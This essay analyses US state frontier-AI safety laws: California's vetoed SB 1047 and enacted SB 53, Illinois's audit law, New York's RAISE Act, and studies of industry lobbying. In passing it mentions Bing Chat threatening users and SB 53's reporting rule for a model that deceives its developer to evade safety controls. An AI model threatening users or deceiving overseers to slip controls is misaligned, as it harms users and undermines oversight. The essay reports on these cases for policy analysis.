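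Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, described the bill's drawbacks more fully in a letter to Wiener dated 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener replied four days later (Wiener, 2024, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*).

Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California, citing Meta's recent decision not to release an advanced model in Europe because of European rules. Wiener replied that moving away would not help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. On his reading, a company that withheld one model but did other business in the state would still have been covered, so Europe is a weak comparison. Wiener also said that people had wrongly predicted the same about California's data-privacy law, but he gave no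 figures.

Lofgren's second objection was that the bill would make the original developer pay when someone else misused its model. The California Chamber of Commerce likewise wanted liability to rest with the user who meant to do harm. California law already holds people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis, so a careless developer could have been sued without SB 1047. But the bill would have made such a suit easier to win, because the attorney general could have obtained the developer's full protocol and audit report, and a court could have considered whether the protocol was worse than those of its competitors.

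Opponents also worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Lofgren said that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off. Wiener replied that developers only had to be able to shut down copies in their own possession, and the final text supports him.

A better argument against the bill concerned open-weight models, and the best evidence for it came from the Assembly committee, which supported the bill. The committee cited leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, that put the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). OpenAI says that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. Altering a model might therefore take only one 65-millionth as much data as training it. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible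 for altered versions until someone had used nearly a third of the original computing power to modify them. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of all those versions.

The move to "reasonable care" made this less of a problem, but developers would still have had to assess the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A company can control most modifications if it keeps its model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model, so the bill did put open-weight developers at a disadvantage. A supporter could answer that the disadvantage was justified, because a model that anyone can strip of its safeguards is more dangerous. But Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), writing to the Assembly speaker after the August amendments, pointed out that someone in another state could publish the same model and Californians could still download it.

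Wiener's main response to concerns about start-ups was the $100 million threshold. A company that spent $20 million training a model would have had no duties under the bill. But the threshold didn't address part of Lofgren's concern, which was that small companies would lose out if large companies stopped giving away the models that small companies build on.

Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulator to protect their own position. Regulatory capture is a common worry, but several of the firms most likely to benefit from it, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed the bill.

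A California Chamber of Commerce poll described a law that could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and found 28% in favour and 46% against. Under the bill's final text, a company could face a first fine of $20 million only if it had spent $200 million on computing power for one model. A YouGov poll for the Economic Security Project, which backed the bill, described catastrophic harms but mentioned no costs, and found 78% in favour. Neither poll is good evidence of what voters would have thought of an accurate description.

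Neither Lofgren, in her two letters, nor Wiener, in his reply, estimated the bill's total cost. Forecasts of a law's total cost are hard to check unless researchers later compare them with what firms paid, as they have for European chemicals law.

Anthropic, which had first asked for substantial amendments, came closest to weighing the bill's costs against its benefits. After the August changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the bill that "we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain and still found some parts concerning or ambiguous. This assessment is useful evidence because Anthropic would have had to pay to comply. But it is a judgement rather than a calculation, and Anthropic doesn't publish its models for download, so it would have avoided the burden that worried Lofgren most.

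### The veto message

Governor Newsom objected to this particular bill in his veto message but accepted much of Wiener's case. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and said that a California-only law might well be justified.

Newsom said he would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Taken literally, a trajectory analysis means measuring what successive models can do and projecting the trend. A governor can ask for such a forecast before anybody is hurt, so this demand is consistent with his refusal to wait.

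Newsom did not say who should do the analysis, when it was due or what result would justify a law, so a legislator could not tell from his veto message whether a new bill would meet his standard. SB 1047 would itself have produced some of the data for that analysis through test records, audits and incident reports.

Newsom also objected that the bill targeted large, expensive models when smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He was right that cost is a crude guide to danger. The state agency could have adjusted the threshold for computing operations every year, which would have partly met his demand for adaptability. But it could not have lowered the $100 million threshold, and the Assembly committee had acknowledged that cheaper dangerous models might require a new law.

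Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener mocked Newsom's reasoning as finding that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both criticisms can be right, because a poor measure of risk can miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. But the obvious remedies conflict, because extending the law to small models would bring in start-ups, and Newsom was also worried about innovation. A law based on measured danger would avoid that conflict, but someone would first have to test the models, which SB 1047 required the largest developers to do.

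Newsom's suggestion that a law should consider whether a system is used in a "high-risk" setting or for critical decisions is less convincing. This makes sense for a system that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, but little sense for biological weapons, since a terrorist could get help from an ordinary chatbot. His warning that the bill might give the public a false sense of security is also weak, because it applies to any law that deals with part of a problem, including the dozen or more AI bills he said he had signed in the previous 30 days.

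Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised these points while the legislature could still amend the bill. Government Technology reported in August that Newsom generally doesn't comment on pending legislation. This habit is a problem because a governor has to accept or reject a bill of this kind as a whole. The veto also ended the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, both of which Lofgren had supported.

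Some of the bill's backers attributed the veto to the tech industry's influence rather than to Newsom's stated reasons. Teri Olle, of the co-sponsor Economic Security California Action, said in the statement from Wiener's office that the outcome demonstrated the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Her evidence was mainly that the bill had failed despite its popularity. Newsom began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, so he openly considered the industry's importance to the state, but that is different from giving in to its money. Members of his own party and prominent academics had made arguments similar to the industry's, and his message would probably read much the same whether they had persuaded him or the companies had pressured him.

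### How much evidence is enough?

Lofgren had told Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation. Wiener replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified help with weapons as a potential threat from their own models. He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that models would soon be able to create new pathogens. The two were mostly arguing about different things, because Lofgren wanted evidence of harm and Wiener was offering evidence of capability. The Assembly committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm.

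Researchers were having a similar argument. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticised a broad group of people, including Lofgren and Newsom, who wanted strong evidence before new regulation.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, is the most careful statement of that view that Casper and colleagues quote. The paper argues that risks should meet a high standard of evidence to justify "highly committal" policy. It calls for researchers to classify the risks and measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. It also calls for a plan that sets out in advance which policies suit which conditions. Casper and colleagues find these goals "unworkably vague", but the plan deserves more credit because it would state what evidence would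 be enough, which Newsom's message did not.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. They conclude that policymakers should not act on such estimates. This is a serious objection to any break-even calculation. But if such estimates are meaningless, they can't justify waiting either, because a legislator who votes no is also judging the risk without better data.

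Some people also demand evidence for harms that have already occurred. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford, who called rules on AI discrimination a "solution in search of a problem" because he saw no "massive evidence" of it. But Lofgren had cited discrimination as her example of a well-documented harm. A standard of evidence helps legislators little if people disagree about whether a documented harm meets it.

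Casper and colleagues first argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and one review found that many tests of AI safety mostly tracked how capable a model was. Technology companies also employ or fund many of the researchers.

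Past success can also be weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986. Ten years without an AI disaster would be similarly weak evidence.

These are good reasons to think that researchers are missing some harms, but they aren't evidence that any particular harm is likely, and a legislator can't correct for the bias without knowing its size. The comparison with *Challenger* is also inconclusive, because one would expect a safe shuttle to complete nine successful flights too.

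Their second argument is more useful for judging SB 1047. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive duties, but say it is a reason to adopt process duties sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including model registration, risk assessments, outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also defend thresholds based on computing power for this purpose. If a threshold covers a harmless model, the result is some unnecessary paperwork.

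By this test, most of SB 1047 was worth passing in 2024, but the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk needed a stronger case. Bommasani's group might have mostly agreed. They applied their high standard to highly committal policy, and they also called for incident reporting and a registry, although they did not say what regulators should do about either. A bill with only the process duties would have given both sides most of what they asked for.

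Casper and colleagues, however, are too quick to dismiss the burden on developers. They call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible", yet they also want developers to write down dangers so that courts can see the documents and compare companies. They note that lawyers often advise companies against writing such things down because an opponent could use them in a lawsuit. If mandatory documents would change how companies behave by exposing them to lawsuits, then the documents are a burden to those companies. The burden may well be justified, but it helps explain why a developer might fight a bill that seems to require only paperwork.

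They also compare today's calls for evidence with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. They print three quotations and ask readers to guess who said them. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from Fred Singer, who argued in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third is from Lofgren and her colleagues about SB 1047.

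The quotations sound alike, but the evidence behind them was very different. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, so by 1965 tobacco was an observed harm with a large death toll. Climate change in 1990 is a closer match to AI, because most of the damage was still a prediction. In both cases, the doubters turned out to be wrong. To find out how often calls for more evidence are mistaken, we would also have to count the warnings about harms that never happened.

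Casper and colleagues also report that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The five include a vice-president of Meta and founders of several AI companies. In October 2024 the authors added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name those affiliations. Readers needed that information, although the ties don't make the argument wrong, and the other twelve authors signed it too.

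One of the five, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. Newsom chose her to help lead the expert group he announced with the veto. In June 2025, the group recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It also accepted predictions based on sound methods as evidence alongside observed harms. This was close to what Casper and colleagues had asked for, and later that year California enacted narrower duties of this kind in SB 53.

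## California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315: narrower duties that became law

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener sponsored both bills, so comparing them gives some idea of what legislators had to drop from a frontier AI bill for it to become law in California. The comparison is imperfect because much besides the text changed during that year.

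### What Wiener gave up

GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the enacted text. The law covers any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
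| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; attorney general could sue for damages | No new duty of care |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Audits | Independent, every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
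| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who reported dangers | Protection for employees who work on safety risks |

SB 1047 would have let a court judge a developer against a standard set by the state. Under SB 53, a large developer must write its own safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, but the law sets no minimum, so a company can lower its chance of a violation by promising little. Customers and journalists can still read those weak promises, and the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

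Someone injured by a careless developer can still sue for negligence, and could quote the developer's own framework in court.

The fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million if a company spent $1 billion on computing power for one model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, but Wiener lowered it and removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns.

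Another amendment matters more for forecast harms because it means developers need not report many near misses. If a developer loses control of a model, or someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the developer has to report it only if someone is injured or dies. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count as a reportable incident without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An event like the Hugging Face break-in would probably have to meet that description to be reportable, unless someone was hurt.

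SB 53's whistleblower protection also leaves out engineers whose jobs do not involve safety risks. They can still report a violation under older California law, but SB 53 does not protect them if they believe that a model is dangerous and that nobody has broken the law.

### What else had changed

The state senate treated the two bills almost identically. It gave final approval to SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9, and to SB 53 by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The narrower duties won no extra votes there, so the governor's change of mind is what needs explaining. Several things could have contributed to it:

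- The bill no longer contained a duty of care, a shutdown requirement or a ban on releasing dangerous models.
- Newsom had a report from experts he had chosen himself.
- Developers' own tests had found more signs of dangerous capabilities.
- Anthropic endorsed SB 53, after giving SB 1047 only qualified support.
- The federal government had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and Congress had not passed a replacement.

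Newsom's published objections to SB 1047 don't settle which of these mattered most. He had complained that the bill singled out large models and might not adapt as the technology changed. But SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves most duties for companies with high revenue. It is also harder to adjust, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, whereas a state agency could have changed SB 1047's computing threshold itself. If those complaints had been decisive, Newsom would have had reason to veto SB 53 too. The removal of the substantive duties is a more likely explanation, and the experts' report may have made it easier for him to sign.

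### The California Report and incomplete evidence

The experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. They did not endorse or oppose any bill. They defended using predictions as evidence by pointing out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would be destructive. The comparison is somewhat weak, because scientists understand bombs far better than they understand whether a chatbot's help would lead to a biological attack.

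They also described an "evidence dilemma", a term they took from an international report by 96 experts. Rules based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but if policymakers wait and AI capabilities improve suddenly, there may be no time to prepare. They recommended policies that produce more evidence, such as outside evaluation, and supported this with three historical examples.

The internet is their example of a missed opportunity. Researchers warned about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, but the underlying weaknesses remained and became harder to fix as the network grew.

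With tobacco, the problem was that cigarette companies concealed their own research, which confirmed that smoking was harmful, and stressed uncertainty in public. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet, and weak federal rules displaced stronger efforts by states. Lawsuits eventually exposed the companies' research. A 1998 settlement required them to pay an estimated $200–240 billion over its first 25 years.

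The energy industry's history is a closer parallel for harms that have been forecast but have not yet happened. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should use forecasts and have independent experts check what companies say about risk.

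The tobacco and energy cases support disclosure more than a duty of care, because those companies already had information that the public needed. If AI developers don't know how dangerous their models are, making them publish what they know will help less. The internet is a better comparison because its designers were not hiding the danger. But Bommasani and colleagues also credit the early design with making the internet's benefits possible, and they don't estimate how much tighter security would have reduced those benefits.

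The report also supplied some of the trajectory analysis that Newsom had asked for. In April 2025, OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The next month, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists. This evidence shows what the models could do, not how likely an attack was, and it depended heavily on what developers chose to publish.

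Bommasani and colleagues separate risks with established evidence, such as scams and bias, from those with "unclear but growing evidence", such as biological attacks and loss of control. SB 53 addresses the second group, so California was willing to legislate on incomplete evidence, but the law mainly requires developers to provide information. California also followed only part of the experts' advice. They wanted outsiders to verify companies' claims, but SB 53 only requires a large developer to explain its approach to using outside evaluators.

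### What developers said, and what compliance might cost

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. It said the bill would write into law practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and would stop competition from pushing companies to disclose less. It also praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worried that precise tests would soon become outdated, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The phrase "prescriptive technical mandates" is somewhat unfair to SB 1047, which let developers design their own tests, although it did require a shutdown capability and audits.

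*Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) describes the signing as the end of a "lobbying battle" with big technology companies, including OpenAI and Meta. The Assembly committee's summary of the bill's opponents lists trade groups rather than individual developers, and Google, which had opposed SB 1047, is not on it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. A company can also let its trade group object on its behalf, so Google's absence does not show that it supported the bill.

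Anthropic's endorsement gave no figure for the cost of compliance, so the staffing numbers here are invented to show its rough scale. Suppose a developer employs 20 people, at $400,000 each per year, to write its framework, prepare its reports and handle incidents. Its annual cost would be $8 million, or 8% of the cost of a $100 million training run and 0.8% of a $1 billion one. If it already employed 15 of those people, the law would add $2 million a year. On these assumptions, the direct cost looks too small to explain a hard-fought lobbying campaign. Companies may have been more concerned about lawsuits that used their published documents, or about stricter laws in other states.

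### First results

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported on 19 December that Anthropic had become the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and describes how the company would respond to an incident. Since Anthropic already published a safety policy, the plan is weak evidence that the law changed its behaviour.

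The public will find it harder to judge the incident reports. Developers send them to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary without company names, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the summaries may have to leave out much of the detail to keep companies anonymous. Enforcement should be more visible, because the attorney general has to file a civil lawsuit to collect a penalty.

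### Illinois requires audits

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that Wiener had dropped. Its governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law largely copies SB 53 but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

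The auditor can see any material reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with the law, describe any material failures and assess the company's internal controls (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). State officials can read the full report, and the company must publish a summary.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the auditors check companies against "their own standards". These audits could therefore catch a company that ignores its own promises, but an auditor could still approve a developer that carefully follows a poor framework.

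The Assembly committee's account of the Illinois audits doesn't include a price. Even a $5 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue only 1% of that revenue, and the largest developers a much smaller share. The staff time and the risk of leaking trade secrets could matter more to those developers than the auditor's fee.

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to anintent's *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits*. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Anthropic already favored rules that went beyond disclosure, and in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and for the power to block unsafe releases. OpenAI's support is more surprising after the fight over SB 53, but it may have wanted similar rules everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws similar enough to form a de facto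 national standard, and a company that already complied with California's would have few new duties apart from the audit.

Pritzker had a different reason to act. He said at the signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, as WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

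### California starts with the auditors

California had repeatedly failed to pass an audit requirement. SB 53 and SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, became law only after losing their audit requirements. In a letter about a related bill, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups argued that companies needed qualified auditors working to clear standards, and called the existing supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent".

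The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but those are still immature for AI, which is a serious objection to the law. Illinois is betting that a legal deadline will create demand for AI audits and that a profession will develop by 2028 to meet that demand.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 has California's Government Operations Agency recognise "independent verification organizations" with the expertise to assess AI systems. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, calls its framework voluntary and says it follows a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel. Developers therefore pay for an SB 813 assessment only if they choose to have one, while the state pays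 to set up the system.

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored SB 813. The Alliance for Secure AI supported it because nobody had reliable standards for deciding who was qualified to test advanced models, and because the bill would let experts update such standards without a new statute. The philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network called the approach flexible because the state would set the goals and accredited experts would check whether AI systems met them.

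TechNet had complained about a lack of standards, but it still opposed SB 813, which addressed that problem. It said a separate Californian standard would add to a patchwork of conflicting state rules. That position is consistent if TechNet wants national or international standards, but California would then have to wait for somebody else to write them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the seven-member commission in an earlier version of the bill could not have expertise in every industry that uses AI. The enacted law gives the work to the state agency instead.

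### Do only cheap process duties pass?

California's legislature passed SB 1047, with its substantive duties included, before it passed SB 53. So it can't be a general rule that legislatures will regulate forecast harms only through inexpensive process duties, as SB 53 alone might suggest. The rule better fits the decisions of Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

Illinois's bill also weakens the claim that duties have to be cheap to pass. An annual audit is probably one of the more expensive process duties, yet no member of the Illinois House voted against the bill requiring it. Companies' positions seem to predict the result better than cost does. Wiener dropped audits when trade groups objected, while Illinois passed them with support from two of the companies that would have to pay for them. A bill's chances may partly shape those positions, since a company has less reason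 to fight a bill that is going to pass anyway. The 2028 start date also made the audits easier to accept.

The evidence that Newsom prefers process duties is stronger. In 2025, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. But he signed SB 243, which requires chatbot operators to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. He chose the milder duties even though the danger was easier to document than that of a biological attack. He did accept stricter rules in September 2026, when he signed child-safety laws with fines of up to $1 million per child for companies that harm children.

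A bill based on Amodei's June proposal would be a better test than SB 53 of how far industry opposition explains why substantive duties are so hard to pass. It would let a government block the release of an unsafe model, and a leading developer would support that power. If the bill still failed, industry opposition would seem a less complete explanation.

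## New York's RAISE Act: lobbying, amendments and campaign money

In June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a frontier AI bill that would have banned the release of dangerous models. Two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, sponsored the bill. Technology companies lobbied against it while Governor Kathy Hochul considered it, and she signed it on 19 December only after legislators agreed to drop the ban. A political group funded by technology investors and executives later spent more than $8 million opposing Bores's campaign for Congress.

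### What changed before the signature

Hochul had a strong bargaining position because the bill would lapse through a "pocket veto", without her openly rejecting it, if she did not sign it by the end of 2025. She used nearly all of that time, and first proposed replacing almost the whole text with one modelled on California's SB 53. Legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed on a version based on the California law that kept some stricter provisions. Hochul then signed the original bill on the condition that the legislature would amend it in the new year through "chapter amendments". Legislators introduced these in January 2026, and the text was final by April. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

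| | Passed in June 2025 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power | Those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
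| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

As in California, the legislature voted for a ban on unsafe releases and the governor stopped it. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that substantive duties may be harder to get past governors than legislators. A governor may feel more responsible for the state's economy, and is easier to lobby because lobbyists have to persuade only one person.

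The new threshold exempts some companies that the June text would have covered, such as a start-up that had spent $300 million on computing power but earned only $50 million a year. This spares young companies with little income, but a model can be dangerous before it has many customers.

Legislators did keep some provisions. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must describe their safety measures "in detail", whereas California law requires them to describe their approach. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, charge large developers fees to fund its work, and publish annual reports from 2028.

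The office may matter more than the 72-hour reporting deadline. New York copied California's narrow definition of an incident, so developers will rarely have anything to report. The office's permanent staff can read developers' annual filings whether or not anything has gone wrong.

It is harder to establish who asked for each change. Hochul proposed the rewrite, and both the release ban and the $100 million threshold disappeared in her negotiations with the legislature. The industry was lobbying against the bill in the same months. The lobbying may have worked, or Hochul may have preferred a law that another large state had just adopted. She may also have had legal concerns after President Trump ordered the Justice Department on 11 December to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Linking a particular amendment to a company would require evidence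 such as a letter or marked-up draft in which the company asked for it before Hochul did.

OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the law once it was signed, so they could accept the final version. Their support is not evidence of what they had said about the June text.

### How lobbying can work

Companies can influence a bill in several ways, and different evidence would reveal each one. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) reviews the research on how this influence works.

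One way is to buy access. Officials have time to meet only some of the people who want to see them, so interest groups compete for their attention, and a donation may be meant to secure a hearing rather than a vote. Companies also hire lobbyists who used to work for the official. Diaries showing that officials met donors but turned away similar non-donors would be good evidence that donations buy access. If a lobbyist lost her clients when her former boss left office, that would suggest they had been paying for the contact rather than her knowledge.

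Companies also supply legislators with information, and because they know more about their models than legislators do, they can choose which facts to share. If a change to a bill followed a company's analysis, and there was some sign that the sponsor had relied on it, that would be evidence of influence. It would not be evidence of impropriety, since the analysis might be right, as the California Chamber of Commerce was when it complained about an exemption in SB 1047.

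A threat to move investment is harder to detect because a company need not state it. Governor Newsom would have known how many leading AI companies were in California without a lobbyist telling him. A written warning followed by a concession would be fairly strong evidence that such a threat had worked. It would also help to know whether companies had left states that passed similar laws, because if they had not, the governor may have been reacting to a bluff.

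Lobbyists spend much of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, and help them do more by providing research, draft amendments and speakers for hearings. Evidence of this would include wording shared between a company's draft and a bill, or payments to groups that campaign for the bill. In early 2026, for example, a coalition asked child-safety organisations in California to endorse its priorities for AI policy. OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and had pledged $10 million. Some of the organisations said they had not known how far OpenAI was involved, and at least two withdrew. The episode shows OpenAI building support through other groups, but it does not show that any law changed as a result.

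The remaining method is spending on elections, either to help friendly candidates or to punish hostile ones. Public records show this spending but not its effect on votes.

### Why spending is a poor measure of influence

Lobbying totals are a flawed way to compare companies' influence. Federal law requires organisations that lobby Congress to report what they spend, but the reports give one sum for all issues, so they do not show what an organisation spent on a single bill. Groll and O'Halloran use a formal model to show a second, less obvious problem.

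In their model, an agency proposes a rule and the regulated industry then lobbies to weaken it. The industry wants no regulation, so its preferred strictness is zero. Lobbying costs the industry money, and it is also unpleasant for the agency, which has to answer objections and perhaps fight lawsuits. Both sides know this in advance. If Congress leaves the agency free to choose, the final strictness of the rule is

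*x* = *A* − *β* / 2*α*,

where *A* is the strictness the agency wants, *β* is how much each unit of lobbying costs the agency, and *α* is how expensive lobbying is for the industry. The formula applies until *x* reaches zero. The table sets *A* at 10 and *α* at 1, and ignores outside shocks.

| Burden of lobbying on the agency (*β*) | Rule the agency proposes | Lobbying by the industry | Final strictness |
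|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agency that doesn't mind being lobbied proposes a rule twice as strict as it wants, because it expects the industry to bargain it down. If the agency dreads the fight, it proposes nothing and the industry gets its way without lobbying, so in this example the industry has the most influence when it lobbies least.

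Real companies also lobby more when there are more bills to fight, so a low lobbying total does not prove that they have already won. But the model shows why a rising total alone cannot prove that their influence is growing. The model is about agencies, although a governor who rewrites a bill to avoid a fight is in much the same position.

### Studies of AI lobbying

To observe industry influence more directly, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts about regulatory capture in AI policy. Interviews can reveal private conversations that leave no public record, but they are evidence of what well-informed people believe is happening. Experts who already worry about capture may be quick to see it, and interviews can't show what a law would have contained without the lobbying.

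Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, instead examined the written comments that anyone can send to a US federal agency when it proposes a rule or asks for information. They gathered comments from 40 dockets, the files for these proposals and requests, on AI at ten agencies. Removing very short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and supplementary attachments left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract every source cited in the comments, and checked the model's accuracy against a sample they had labelled by hand.

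They were testing for "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match. Businesses cited less evidence in these comments than every other kind of organisation, the opposite of what information capture would produce. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nine or ten for universities and civil society organisations. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

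Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and government sources more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make informal arguments in their own names and leave the legal case to their associations. This would fit the fight over SB 53 in California, where the listed opponents were mostly trade groups.

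They also looked at how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. About half of business comments did so, which was not reliably different from other groups. Just 38 commenters, including businesses, civil society groups, universities and trade associations, made 55% of the self-citations. The researchers write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but their results don't support this. Universities had written 40% of the research articles they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. Businesses did stand out for citing work that had not yet been through peer review, which made up 64% of the articles they cited from their own staff, but this comes from only 117 citations.

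The study is good evidence that companies are not overwhelming federal agencies with citations, but much weaker evidence about their influence. The researchers did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, and many of the dockets have not led to a rule. A company could also describe its own unpublished test results, which might impress a regulator more than ten citations would. The study also did not cover other channels companies have, including private meetings and testimony to Congress.

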